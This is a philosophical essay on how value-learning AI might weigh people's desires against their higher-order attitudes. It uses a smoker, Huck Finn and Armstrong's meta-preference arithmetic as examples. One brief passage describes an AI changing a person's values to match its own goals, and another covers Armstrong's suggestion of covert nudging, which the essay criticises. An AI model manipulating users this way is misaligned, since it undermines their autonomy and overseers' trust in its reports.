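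A wholehearted decision also makes the rejected desire external to the person. Frankfurt describes a man who wants to compliment an acquaintance on an achievement but notices a spiteful wish to injure him. By siding with the wish to compliment, the man makes the spite an outside force, even if he still feels it. The philosopher David Velleman thought this was more like an illness than a cure. His example was Freud's Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred. On Velleman's reading, the patient fell ill because he tried to cut himself off from the hatred. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness, while a person who disowns her spite can be fully aware of it.

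That reply separates the two processes, but Velleman also made a simpler point, that the spite is still the man's. Peeters illustrates this by recasting the example with a student whose rival gets a better grade. The student sides with his desire to congratulate her, perhaps because he hates to look like a bad loser. The self he constructs by this decision is the one he wants other people to see. A value learner that deleted his jealousy from its model would then be helping him maintain his public image.

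In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt replaces the decision with a state he calls satisfaction. A person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, and satisfaction is "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter" the condition of her mind. She doesn't have to approve of, believe or do anything. Satisfaction stops the regress because it is an absence rather than another attitude, so it makes no sense to ask whether she is satisfied with it too.

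But many things can leave a person with no inclination to reconsider a desire. Suppose two smokers wish to quit, and neither is inclined to reconsider that wish. One settled the matter after years of thought, while the other has been nursing her mother for months and is too tired to reconsider anything. Both count as satisfied with the wish. Velleman raised depression as a possible cause, and Peeters adds resignation, boredom and laziness.

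Frankfurt said that the absence of any desire to change must not be "wantonly unselfconscious", so the person needs some awareness of her state of mind. Peeters replies that Frankfurt had earlier held that reflection requires a hierarchy of desires. If being reflective means having a further attitude, the regress starts again, and if it doesn't, satisfaction looks much like the wanton's indifference. A defender could say that the smoker only has to have understood her state of mind and not been moved to change it. That excludes someone who has never noticed her wish, but not the exhausted carer, who may understand herself well.

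*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* argues that critics who say Frankfurt's account lacks normative foundations have often missed his aim, which was to avoid people caring about things passively. On this reading, the fact that someone can be satisfied with a bad desire is not an objection to his account. But exhaustion remains a problem, because it is a passive way to care about something and still passes his test.

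Satisfaction is also a problem for a designer because it is easy to produce. An assistant that reminded the smoker about quitting forty times a day might well make her stop wanting to argue.

The MIT OpenCourseWare notes also point to a late reply to Watson in which Frankfurt allowed that people can identify with a desire they don't approve of, or one they think trivial. If so, a system that asks people which desires they endorse isn't measuring identification as Frankfurt came to defend it.

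### Generators and patches

A value learner needs a procedure that finishes, whichever account of authority is true. Steiner observes that an infinite tower of meta-preferences can't exist in reality. A designer could copy the finite number of levels that a human brain computes, but this tends towards imitating people perfectly, which is not the purpose of value learning. He describes two alternatives to this.

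On the generator view, each level produces the one below it. Because the same mind computes all the levels, the designer can look for a fixed point, a set of values that stays unchanged when the person uses it to judge itself. There may be several, so Steiner would want one whose judgements resemble people's in easy cases.

He prefers the patch view, which starts from ordinary preferences and treats higher levels as corrections that quickly become small. Suppose, for illustration, that the smoker's opinion of her craving changes its weight by 0.5, and each further level makes a correction a fifth as large as the last. The next level contributes 0.1, and the infinitely many levels after that contribute at most 0.025 in total, so the system can ignore them.

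Steiner suggests how an AI might find such a correction. People can say what someone would do if she were a better person by drawing on ready-made ideas of improvement, without simulating years of reflection. An AI asked for Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition could use similar ideas. This takes little computation, but the result will include whatever clichés about self-improvement the AI has learned, and Steiner grants that designers might want to simulate reflection more explicitly.

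The patch view depends on each correction being smaller than the last, which may not happen. The smoker could disown her craving, then disown her disapproval as prudery, then suspect that she calls it prudery only as an excuse to smoke, with each step fully cancelling the one before.

Armstrong's research agenda prevents an endless chain of higher levels by ordering meta-preferences so that each can refer only to those below it. Since a person has finitely many, one of them is at the top, and nothing adjusts it. In Armstrong's formula, a preference counts even if nobody has endorsed it, so stopping at the top one isn't the arbitrary stop that Watson complained about. This avoids the regress, but it gives up Frankfurt's idea that a desire needs the person's backing to count as her own.

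How many levels of desire a system needs to consult depends on how people think. A reader of one of Armstrong's posts, about people whose values depend on which philosopher they happen to meet, asked why a system couldn't keep appealing to higher levels. It could show a person that her view depends on the introduction she got and see how she responds. The reply was that most people have at most two levels, which the reader said didn't match his own introspection. Another commenter thought that people with conflicting values, such as someone who believes in markets and worries about global warming, mostly resolve the tension through feelings and social pressure. A further objection was that anyone can keep asking "why?" for dozens of layers, sometimes returning to earlier answers.

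The participants partly settled this by distinguishing the causes of a preference from the articulated meta-preferences that explain it. A smoker's wish to quit may have dozens of layers of causes, including the aunt, but she may have formed only one opinion about that wish. Two levels seems a plausible guess for articulated opinions, though nobody in the discussion offered data. A limit of two levels would still allow the circles, because two values on the same level can refer to each other.

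### Two values in a loop

Suppose the smoker believes both that she should stick to her plans and that she should follow her mood, each with a weight of 0.6. When she thinks as a planner, she disowns her moods completely, and when she is in the mood, she disowns her plans completely, so the endorsement in each direction is −1.

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong avoids loops by averaging over the possible orders of the values, of which there are two here. In each order, the first value keeps its 0.6 and the second falls to 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so each value averages 0.3.

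The generator view would instead require both weights to be right at once. If *x* is the adjusted weight of planning and *y* that of following her mood, then:

*x = max(0, 0.6 − y)* and *y = max(0, 0.6 − x)*

Any two non-negative weights that add up to 0.6 satisfy both equations, so planning's weight could be anything from 0 to 0.6.

If she fully endorses each value from the standpoint of the other, whichever comes first gets 0.6 and the other gets 1.2, for an average of 0.9. The equations become *x = 0.6 + y* and *y = 0.6 + x*. Substituting gives *x = 1.2 + x*, which no number satisfies. If she endorses them at half strength, the equations have exactly one solution in both cases.

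| How she regards each value from the standpoint of the other | Average over orders | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Disowns it fully (−1) | 0.3 each | any pair adding up to 0.6 |
| Disowns it by half (−0.5) | 0.45 each | 0.4 each |
| Endorses it by half (0.5) | 0.75 each | 1.2 each |
| Endorses it fully (1) | 0.9 each | none |

A reader of Armstrong's post suggested another method. It makes copies of the values at many levels, lets each level judge only the one below, and takes the limit as the number of levels grows. With full disapproval, both values start with a weight of 0.6 at the top, fall to 0 one level down, and return to 0.6 at the next. The weights keep alternating, so the smoker's values would depend on whether the number of levels was odd or even. The reader had foreseen this possibility and thought it might be a way of handling contradictions. With half-strength disapproval,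 the weights go 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and so on, approaching the fixed point of 0.4. Each correction is half the size of the last, which is the kind of shrinking that Steiner's patches need.

Exactly one set of weights satisfies the equations, for any number of values, if the endorsements and disapprovals each value receives add up to less than 1 when their signs are ignored. Repeated adjustment then finds those weights from any starting point. Both results hold because each round of adjustment shrinks any error in the weights toward zero.

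The test is stricter than necessary. To state the exact condition, let *E* be the table of endorsements, with a row for each value receiving them and a column for each value giving them, and let *I* be the identity matrix. The equations have a single solution for every set of starting weights, including negative ones, exactly when every principal minor of *I − E* is positive. (A principal minor is the determinant left after deleting zero or more rows and the columns with the same numbers.) For two values, this requires the product of their endorsements of each other to be below 1. The condition fails if both fully endorse or both fully disapprove of each other, since the product is then 1, but it holds at half strength, where the product is 0.25.

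Some weights still have a single solution when the condition fails, though it may be alarming. Suppose planning starts at 0.7 instead of 0.6, with full disapproval in both directions. The only fixed point gives planning 0.7 and her moods nothing, while averaging gives them 0.4 and 0.3. On the generator view, whether half of her outlook counts would depend on a difference of 0.1, which no questionnaire could measure reliably.

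Mutual endorsement has a different fault. Each value's weight raises the weights of the others, which raise it in turn. Suppose she values punctuality, thrift, tidiness, fitness and sobriety, each with an initial weight of 0.6, and mildly endorses each from the standpoint of every other, at 0.2. With *n* such values, the fixed point for each weight is 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.2(*n* − 1)). This gives 0.6 for one value alone, 0.75 each for two, and 3.0 each for all five. With a sixth value, the denominator is zero and there is no solution.

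Now suppose she also loves late evenings with her friends, with a weight of 0.9, and none of her other values bears on this. This value starts as the strongest of the six but ends with less than a third of the weight of punctuality. Averaging over orders inflates the other five values less, because approval can't go round the loop within a single order. It gives them about 0.89 each, but ten such values would get about 1.56 each.

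One could defend some of this, since values that fit together may be more central to a person's life than an isolated taste, and coherence is a respectable reason to trust a belief. But the same arithmetic would give extra weight to a bigot's prejudices if they support one another, or to the system of rules a woman with anorexia has built around eating. It also undermines Armstrong's rule that no value may endorse itself, because two near-copies of a value can endorse each other.

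Armstrong mentions existing tools for handling circular reasoning, including Scott Aaronson's "eigenmorality", which ranks people's morality by how they treat other moral people. Such methods can keep the total weight constant, so nothing grows without limit, but a clique can still take a large share. Armstrong chose averaging because it always gives an answer, and said there was no real insight in the mathematics.

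### Preferences about the result

Some meta-preferences apply to themselves, without a second preference being involved. "Simple values should count more" is a simple value, so it increases its own weight. "I want my values to be complex" is also simple, so it could undermine itself.

A preference can weaken itself without creating a paradox. Suppose someone has a preference, with a weight of 0.6, that simple values should count less, and it applies to itself at full strength. Its adjusted weight must satisfy *x = 0.6 − x*, which gives 0.3. The problem returns if weights are all or nothing. A rule to ignore every simple value then requires the system to ignore the rule itself, but once the system does, it no longer has a reason to ignore it.

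Other preferences concern the finished utility function. Armstrong describes people who are attracted to the simplicity of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being. Some of them would find 99.99% total utilitarianism with 0.01% of something else much worse than the pure version. Adding up weighted preferences almost always produces such a mixture. The system should also count the preference for simplicity before it computes the result, but it can't measure how simple the result is until afterward.

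A wish to agree with the AI is riskier to count. Suppose the system predicts that the smoker's desire to quit will end up with a weight of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and so gives it a weight of 0.5. In either case, the AI's goals won't match her values. She might reasonably want her future values to be close to the AI's goals, but a system that counted this preference could satisfy it by changing her until her desire to quit had a weight of 0.5.

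Armstrong thinks almost everyone also has some urge not to be told what they want. If a machine told the smoker that she really preferred health, she might insist on cigarettes on principle, and she might insist on health if it told her she preferred cigarettes. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he observes that if a person would object equally to every answer, her objection doesn't favour any of them, and the system may as well ignore it. If she would object more to some answers than others, the system can try to reduce her objections and trade them off against her other values.

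That works for objections to the content of an answer. In his later agenda, he recognises that people may accept the content but object to having it imposed on them. He suggests that the AI offer a first version and refine it with them. He also suggests that, if the result were safe enough, designers might want the AI to nudge people subtly towards it. A reader replied that anyone who discovered the nudging would rebel more and trust the AI less, which seems right. If the AI nudged the smoker, her agreement would also no longer be evidence that the system had described her correctly.

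Armstrong left these cases open partly because he had no formal language for them, and he expected formal paradoxes to be easier to handle than the urge to rebel. He was willing to let people's meta-preferences control more of the procedure if someone found a method that always reaches an answer and doesn't boost some preferences through feedback. The fixed-point equations can fail to reach an answer, and they can also produce this feedback. Averaging always reaches an answer but still boosts cliques.

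Steiner accepts circular reasoning more readily. In *Goodhart*, he discusses the fear that an AI pursuing an approximation of people's true values will push the world into states where the approximation no longer matches those values. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.) He replies that there are no true values for the approximation to miss. People are physical systems, and several descriptions of what a person wants can fit the same brain equally well. A system should choose among them by learning how people want it to model them, and it goes wrong if it models them in a way their meta-preferences condemn. But it has to use some model of people to learn their meta-preferences. Steiner admits that this is self-referential but sees no need for a deeper justification.

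If Steiner is right that there is nothing further to discover, it is a mistake to demand an endorsement that needs no endorsement itself. His view causes little difficulty when all the acceptable descriptions lead to similar decisions, and he wants an AI to avoid pushing the world into situations where they don't. The smoker with the two opposed values is already in such a situation. A model that counts only her plans and one that counts only her moods are each endorsed by the preferences they count, but they lead to opposite decisions when she asks for cigarettes on a Monday she had planned to spend without them. Steiner himself lists how to turn higher-order preferences into changes in the learning procedure as an unsolved problem.

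## Which level should win when they conflict

The smoker example favours second-order desires because her higher-level attitude happens to be the sensible one. In other conflicts, the higher-level attitude seems mistaken.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn is helping his friend Jim escape slavery. As their raft nears the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never harmed Huck, and Jim now says he will steal his own children if their owner won't sell them. Huck decides to turn Jim in and immediately feels better. But as Huck paddles away, Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting runaways ask whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, finds that he can't, and says the man is white.

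Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), points out that all of Huck's reasons are on the side of his conscience. Huck has arguments about property and about what he owes Miss Watson. Against these he has only his feeling for Jim, and he regards giving in to it as weakness. Bennett's subject is the relation between sympathy and bad morality, and he doesn't discuss levels of desire. But Huck tries to brace himself to report Jim, so he seems to want his conscience to move him, which is close to a second-order volition against his sympathy.

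Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) call this inverse akrasia in *Praise, blame and the whole self*. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement, and inverse akrasia is doing the right thing by acting against it. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that Huck deserves praise, and that theories which trace accountable action to reflective reason or higher-order volitions cannot explain why.

A defender of the hierarchy could deny that Huck has a settled second-order volition, since on the way to the shore he isn't certain whether he is glad he set out. He could then be someone whose desires, in Frankfurt's account, move him without his participation. This fits what Huck does, but it makes his kindness something that merely happened to him, which is hard to reconcile with admiring him for it.

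*Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* gives a more flattering explanation, treating Huck as a case of what the philosopher Bernard Williams called moral incapacity. On this reading, Huck's moral identity makes him unable to betray Jim. Frankfurt's later work allows for this. As Whittingham explains in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, Frankfurt came to think that loving someone limits what a person can will, and that such limits show what the person identifies with. Huck's friendship could then be more his own than the principles he picked up in Missouri. However, this answer gives authority to what Huck cares about instead of to his second-order desire.

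The best reply is that Arpaly and Schroeder are explaining praise and blame, and that Huck's choice is right mainly because of what it does for Jim. Both points could be consistent with a theory about which desires are truly Huck's, or which are good for him. But a system working for Huck would still have to respond if he asked for help finding the slave-hunters. It should refuse for Jim's sake, whichever of Huck's desires is more truly his own, and no rule for ranking one person's preferences provides that reason.

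Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who organised the murder of millions and praised his men for doing it while remaining "decent fellows". Himmler followed a bad morality over his sympathy. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to an inner division. But Huck's case doesn't show that people should always side with feeling, because sympathy can also be wrong, as when a mother can't bear to hand her screaming child to the doctor. Bennett therefore wants people to test their principles against their sympathies without giving their sympathies "a blank cheque". He adds that principles can help people through periods when they are depressed, angry or mean.

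*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* (2020) raises a related problem for views on which people are responsible for all and only the conduct that expresses what they truly value and care about, whether or not they endorse it. Inverse enkrasia is doing wrong by following a mistaken evaluative judgement. If Huck had overcome his feelings and handed Jim over, he would have acted against what he most cared about. These views would seem to excuse him, but most readers would blame him.

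### Shame about a harmless desire

Higher-level attitudes can also be wrong about harmless desires. A man whose parents treated rest as laziness may still be ashamed, at fifty, of wanting to spend Sunday afternoon reading a novel, and sincerely wish he didn't want to. A system following Armstrong's early rule would classify this desire as a bias and help him find chores instead.

Marilyn Friedman criticised the hierarchical picture in *Autonomy and the split-level self* (1986). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, she thought it begged the question to assume an uncaused "true self" at the top of the hierarchy. Droege's *Life as an Adjunct* describes Friedman's example of a woman who puts care for home and family above everything else, but wants relief from the burden and insecurity of being a homemaker. On a strict hierarchy, she should resist that desire as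 a temptation. Friedman takes continued dissatisfaction as a sign that the woman's principle needs revising, and holds that she can act autonomously by rejecting the principle. On this view, people should also use their higher values to evaluate their first-order desires, so neither level has priority.

A hierarchical theorist could answer that when the woman reconsiders, she forms a new higher-order attitude, which gives her desire for relief its standing. First-order desires would then count as evidence, but higher-order attitudes would still settle the conflict. This view is reasonable and explains why one bad afternoon shouldn't overturn a principle. But a theorist who takes it concedes a good deal to Friedman. A system that deleted the woman's wish for relief because she disowned it would remove evidence that might have changed her mind.

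The theorist could instead disqualify the man's shame because of its history. John Christman, who defended the "split-level self" against Friedman, later proposed that whether a person is autonomous depends partly on how she came to have her desires. As with Dworkin's condition, the difficulty is telling education from manipulation. People acquire most of their values before they can assess them, including many they are later glad to have. Someone may, for example, be grateful for her love of music and still resent the parent who forced it on her.

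Friedman's method depends on the person being dissatisfied. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman whose society has taught her that women should be subordinate to men. She reflects on her life, thinks it is good, and endorses her own submissiveness. If she has no contrary desire, the method has nothing to test her values against. *Autonomy, ethical* suggests that she lacks a capacity to reflect critically on her higher-order values, which is plausible, but a system could not detect this by looking for a conflict between her levels of desire.

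Droege makes the opposite objection, that Friedman asks for too much unity. Droege had chosen poorly paid temporary teaching so that she could put her family first. She endorses that choice as a mother but rejects it as a philosopher because it limits her career. She has reflected on both commitments and holds them equally strongly, so she denies that either is less a part of her. A system that waited for her to integrate the two before helping her might never help her.

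### Four rules on the same cases

A designer could adopt any of four rules for conflicts between levels. The table shows how each applies to the smoker who wants to quit and to Huck in his canoe.

| Rule | The smoker | Huck | Clearest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The higher level always wins | helps her quit | helps him turn Jim in | Huck, and the man ashamed of his novels |
| The stronger preference wins | buys cigarettes while the craving is stronger | protects Jim if his sympathy is stronger | the smoker |
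| The levels revise each other until they cohere | she may quit or make peace with smoking | he may reject slavery or lose his sympathy | gives no single answer for either |
| Evaluative judgement decides, at any level | helps her quit if she judges smoking not worth it | helps him turn Jim in | Huck |

Armstrong moved from the first rule towards the second. His examples of preferences that could survive a weak meta-preference include a strong love for a particular person and empathy for an enemy, and Huck's feeling for Jim is the sort of attachment he had in mind. But strength is hard to define. If it means the power to move someone to act, then the stronger desire is always the one the person acts on, and the system would approve every relapse.

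Depth is a better measure. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that people deserve more praise or blame for an action when its motives are better integrated into their whole personality. To be well integrated, motives must run deep and not conflict with other deep ones. The smoker's craving may be forceful yet conflict with most of what she cares about. Huck's sympathy runs deep, although his conscience may too. But depth doesn't distinguish good motives from bad ones. If Himmler's principles were deeply embedded in his personality, he deserves more blame for acting on them, and their depth gives a system no reason to help him do so.

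Mutual revision could end in very different places, though it otherwise seems the most attractive of the four. Bennett's figures found several ways to reduce the conflict. The poet Wilfred Owen went to war as an enthusiastic soldier and became nearly a pacifist because of what he saw there. Huck gives up on morality and decides to do whatever comes handiest. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards may have been as coherent as Owen, but he seems to have had little pity to overcome. He argued that the saints in heaven will not feel sorry for the damned, because they will know that God does not pity the damned.

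Some philosophers restrict which attitudes count. In Laura Ekstrom's theory, as Whittingham describes it, a preference is authorised only if the person formed it in the search for the good and it coheres with her other preferences and beliefs. This would exclude the smoker's wish to quit if it came purely from vanity, but not Edwards's views, since he was presumably searching for the good too.

Armstrong objects to coherence for a different reason. In his Future of Life Institute interview, he says that the easiest way to make preferences and meta-preferences agree is to have very simple preferences, or none that favour anything. Minds that started out very different could therefore end up alike and lose most of what they originally cared about. He imagines wanting to be more compassionate, with each improved version of himself wanting the same. These versions come to value insects as much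 as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally remove the humans because humans damage mountains. Armstrong's remedy is to require approval at every step from the original person and each later version. This would protect Huck's friendship with Jim from idealisation that goes too far, but it would also help protect the principles Huck learned in Missouri.

*Autonomy and Orthonomy* describes a strict version of the fourth rule, which is close to Watson's theory. Under this version, a person's desires should be exactly as strong as the corresponding values are in her deliberation, and she doesn't have to endorse each desire separately. This works well for the smoker. But Huck gives Jim's freedom no weight in his deliberation, so his sympathy for Jim should have no strength either. Giving Huck more information might not help, because he already knows Jim well. As Bennett observes, it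 never occurs to Huck that a person can't be owned. A system could correct his judgement only by drawing that conclusion for him, which means using someone else's moral standard.

The table already relies on a moral judgement, because it treats a rule as failing with Huck on the grounds that slavery is wrong. Bennett admits that by a "bad morality" he can only mean one whose principles he deeply disapproves of. A designer in Huck's Missouri could have tested the same four rules and preferred the first because it returned Jim to his owner. Checking rules against present moral opinion therefore can't show that they would correct present moral mistakes. Mutual revision has no fixed end point, but it has an advantage here because it lets Huck's sickness in the canoe count against his principles, while deferring to his higher-order wish or his considered judgement does not.

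### Wishes that come from wanting approval

Huck got his conscience from the people around him, and the smoker may have got her wish to quit in the same way. Second-order desires may therefore mostly reflect what people expect others to admire.

In *Approving reinforces low-effort behaviors* (2011), Scott Alexander added a third category to neuroscientists' distinction between wanting, which moves people to pursue something, and liking, which is enjoying it. He called it approving, which is feeling that a desire fits the person one means to be. A smoker may want a cigarette that she neither likes nor approves of. She may also approve of running every morning without wanting to or enjoying it. Alexander attributes this to how little effort approving takes. Saying that she plans to take up running earns her some admiration straight away, while running is hard work, so she can approve of it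 for years without doing it.

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, proposes that people have an innate drive, "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant to be approved of by people they admire. Imagining that approval is also pleasant, so the drive affects people's self-image even when they are alone. Byrnes thinks this helps explain why people experience some desires as their own and others as mere urges. If his hypothesis is right, what Frankfurt called identification may partly reflect what an admired audience would think.

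A desire's social origin doesn't disqualify it by itself. The smoker's craving also has outside causes, including nicotine and perhaps a lot of advertising. Droege grants that society may have taught her to value cooperation and preserving relationships, but argues that this alone is no reason to reject those values.

A more useful question is whether the smoker would have acquired the wish even if smoking did her no harm. Suppose she got it from an aunt who nursed people with lung disease. The aunt disapproved because of the damage she had seen, so the wish carries some information about that damage. If the aunt merely thought smoking unladylike, she would have disapproved of a harmless cigarette just as much. Later in the novel, Huck feels guilty about an event he had no part in, and complains that a person's conscience troubles him whether he does right or wrong. He exaggerates, but guilt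 that people feel whether or not they did wrong is poor evidence of wrongdoing.

Droege suggests that people can sometimes detect such influence themselves. A woman who says she would have been an architect if it weren't for gender stereotypes has identified the pressure that changed her choice, but someone who doesn't recognise the pressure can't do this. The smoker could be asked whether she would still want to quit if nobody could ever find out, but this is less reliable than it sounds because, on Byrnes's account, she would still imagine an audience when she answered.

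The smoker may also value approval. If she wants to quit because she can't stand her daughter's disappointment, the system has learned that her daughter's respect matters to her, but less about what she thinks of cigarettes. The debunking argument therefore weakens her wish as evidence that smoking is bad for her. It gives much less reason to think that other people may disregard the wish, since a person can have the right to decide for herself even when her reasons came from her family.

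### Terrible meta-preferences

Some people's higher-order preferences are bad by almost anyone's standards except their own. Armstrong's synthesis doesn't filter out malice, but in the interview he suggests dealing with it later, when a system combines many people's preferences. Selfish preferences can compete for resources, but a desire for others to suffer needs different treatment. He finds the boundary hard to draw. Enjoying an opponent's defeat at chess seems fine to him, but wanting to see someone slowly lowered into boiling acid does not, so he would perhaps tone such preferences down according to how bad they are. This would protect other people, but it wouldn't help the man who despises his own need for rest.

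Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, made a broader objection in the comments on Armstrong's *A theory of human values*. He was unsure whether moral realism was true and worried that Armstrong's scheme assumed it was false. If total utilitarianism turned out to be true, for example, a synthesis that devoted only a small fraction of the universe's resources to it would be terrible. He would worry less if the system followed the meta-preferences of someone like the philosopher William MacAskill, but he thought many people had terrible ones. Even people with better meta-preferences would reach conflicting conclusions, which can't all be right if there is a single moral truth. He concluded that avoiding disaster might take "metaphilosophical paternalism", which seems to mean making sure people reason well about philosophy even when their own standards don't demand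 it.

Armstrong's first reply was to give bad meta-preferences less weight than the preferences below them. This works for Huck, whose sympathy is better than his principles, but the same weighting would fail if applied to everyone, including a bigot who is ashamed of his prejudice. Armstrong also doubted that moral realism was coherent. He asked its defenders to define their terms and prove their claims, and said he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons for a particular theory. He wouldn't much mind adding some realist assumptions, since he was aiming only for adequacy.

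Dai then asked what the system would do for MacAskill, who wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. To respect that meta-preference, the system would apparently have to learn to do philosophy well, and nobody knows how to teach it that. Armstrong answered that one could simulate MacAskill until he was satisfied. Armstrong expected his own procedure to produce a result that MacAskill would find understandable but rather ad hoc. The procedure would therefore serve people who care a lot about reflection less well than they would like.

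The remaining disagreement was about timing. Armstrong wants a stable utility function, so any mistake in it would last. Dai feared that competition to build advanced AI would lock in people's values before anyone understood how to improve them. Dai saw a small hope that philosophers would find a method most of them could accept, as mathematicians and scientists have. Otherwise, he thought, the world would need to coordinate to remove the competitive pressure. Another commenter replied that designers must eventually hand control to some framework chosen in advance, and that Armstrong's might already be close to a reasonable one.

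Huck's case favours Dai on this point. If Huck's utility function had been fixed while he was paddling for the shore, it might have preserved his belief that Jim was property. Bennett says he accepts every part of his own morality but is sure it could change in ways he would later be glad of. Anyone who believes the same about their own morality has a reason not to make their present meta-preferences permanent. The objection is much weaker against an assistant that declines to buy cigarettes this week, because the smoker can change the assistant's instructions next week.

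### The economists' version of the dispute

Economists have had a similar argument about how governments and companies should present choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" such as placing fruit where diners will see it first, said that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". To apply that standard, someone has to decide which of a person's judgements to use.

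Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen by reasoning correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. A diner who takes cake or fruit depending on which is in front may not have made any error in reasoning. She may simply find whatever she sees first more appealing, in which case removing errors would reveal no hidden ranking of cake and fruit. Sugden prefers to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people, including opportunities to act on preferences that change.

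In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman deny that the patient, planning side of a person is automatically the true one. If someone resolves to diet and later eats the cake, her preferences are inconsistent, but that doesn't show which one is mistaken. Her resolution could have been too strict. Whitman had earlier applied the economist Ronald Coase's argument that harm between two parties runs both ways. Smoking today harms the smoker's future self, but giving it up for her future self's sake harms her present self.

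Sunstein defended the standard in *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* (2018) by distinguishing the kinds of case it applies to. Some people already have a clear preference, and a nudge helps them satisfy it, as a navigation app does for a driver. Others have a self-control problem that a nudge can help them overcome. Self-control cases give him his best reply to Sugden about the smoker, because she actually complains about her craving, whereas an economist has to infer the diner's hidden ranking, if the diner has one.

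Sugden can still reply that wanting to be healthier is different from asking someone to steer her choices. By his standard, a system would do better to offer her help with quitting and leave the cigarettes available. Rizzo and Whitman's point also still holds, because her complaint shows that her desires conflict but not that the desire behind the complaint is the right one. If she asked to be refused cigarettes next Monday, the system would have firmer grounds to act, since she would have chosen the interference as well as the goal.

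Sunstein concedes that the standard gives no unique answer when people would be content with more than one outcome, or when the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. For example, a smoker might be glad to have quit if the system helped her, and equally glad to have kept smoking if it didn't. She would approve of either policy, so the designer would need some other reason to choose between them.

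## Whether meta-preferences can be recovered from behaviour and speech

To apply any rule for settling conflicts between levels of desire, a system needs to know what the smoker thinks of her craving. It has to infer this from what she buys, which streets she avoids, what she says, and how other people interpret her. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits what anyone can learn from such evidence, and the limit also applies to preferences about preferences.

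### Five readings of one smoker

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, a policy is a complete description of what someone does in every situation. They suppose that the system already knows the smoker's policy, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. It then looks for a planner *p* and a reward function *R* that together produce the policy π:

*p(R) = π*

Any reward function *R* can satisfy this equation, because there is a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π.

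When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They show that three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation of it can be. A fourth is about as simple as the sensible explanation but attributes exactly the opposite desires to the person.

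| Reading | What the smoker wants | How she chooses | What a system serving her would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | some pleasure from cigarettes, and healthy lungs much more | overweights whatever is close | help her quit |
| Fully rational | whatever she does at each moment | takes the best action available | keep her supplied |
| Fully anti-rational | anything except what she does | takes the worst action available | get her to do something else, whatever she is doing |
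| Indifferent | nothing in particular | follows a fixed script | nothing, since no outcome is better for her |
| Sensible, reversed | damaged lungs, and no pleasure from cigarettes | gets her own wants backwards | damage her lungs |

In the fully rational reading, the reward function gives 1 to the action she takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, which is always the one she takes. The anti-rational reading changes the sign of the reward and has the planner pick the action with the lowest reward. The last row reverses both the reward and the planner of the sensible reading in the same way.

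The first three absurd readings are simple because they contain little besides the policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest description of everything the smoker does takes 10,000 bits. No fitting pair can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function would reproduce the policy. An absurd pair takes perhaps 50 bits more than the policy. The sensible pair must also specify how strongly each bias affects her. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of her biases must include thousands of such details. If they add 500 bits, and each bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the sensible pair starts out 2⁴⁵⁰ times less likely than an absurd one.

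Armstrong and Mindermann call this last step a conjecture. Nobody has written down the sensible pair, so they can't measure its complexity. They argue instead from how much information it would have to contain and from the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The theorem also assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one a single character could stand for the sensible pair. The reversed reading needs no conjecture, since reversing two signs takes only a few bits. A strict preference for simplicity might favour one of the two by those few bits, but changing the programming language could undo that.

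The reversed reading is worth taking seriously because opposite wants can explain the same ordinary action. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, though Bob has been playing confidently. She may want his money and trust the odds that her hand is better. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. People would normally decide between these explanations by watching Alice in other situations, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that doing so involves many normative assumptions.

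This kind of ambiguity is harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes all the same predictions, so an engineer could use either. Two accounts of the smoker's preferences can also agree on every prediction, but a system that acts on her preferences would help her quit under one account and damage her lungs under the other.

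### The same problem one level up

Armstrong and Mindermann don't extend their theorem to meta-preferences, but the extension is short. Let *M* be a table of the smoker's meta-preferences, which gives each of her desires a number from −1 (disowned) to 1 (endorsed). Take any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour, and define a new planner that receives *M* and ignores it:

*p\*(R, M) = p(R) = π*

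The new planner reproduces all her behaviour, including her purchases and remarks, whatever numbers *M* contains. Her behaviour therefore doesn't constrain those numbers.

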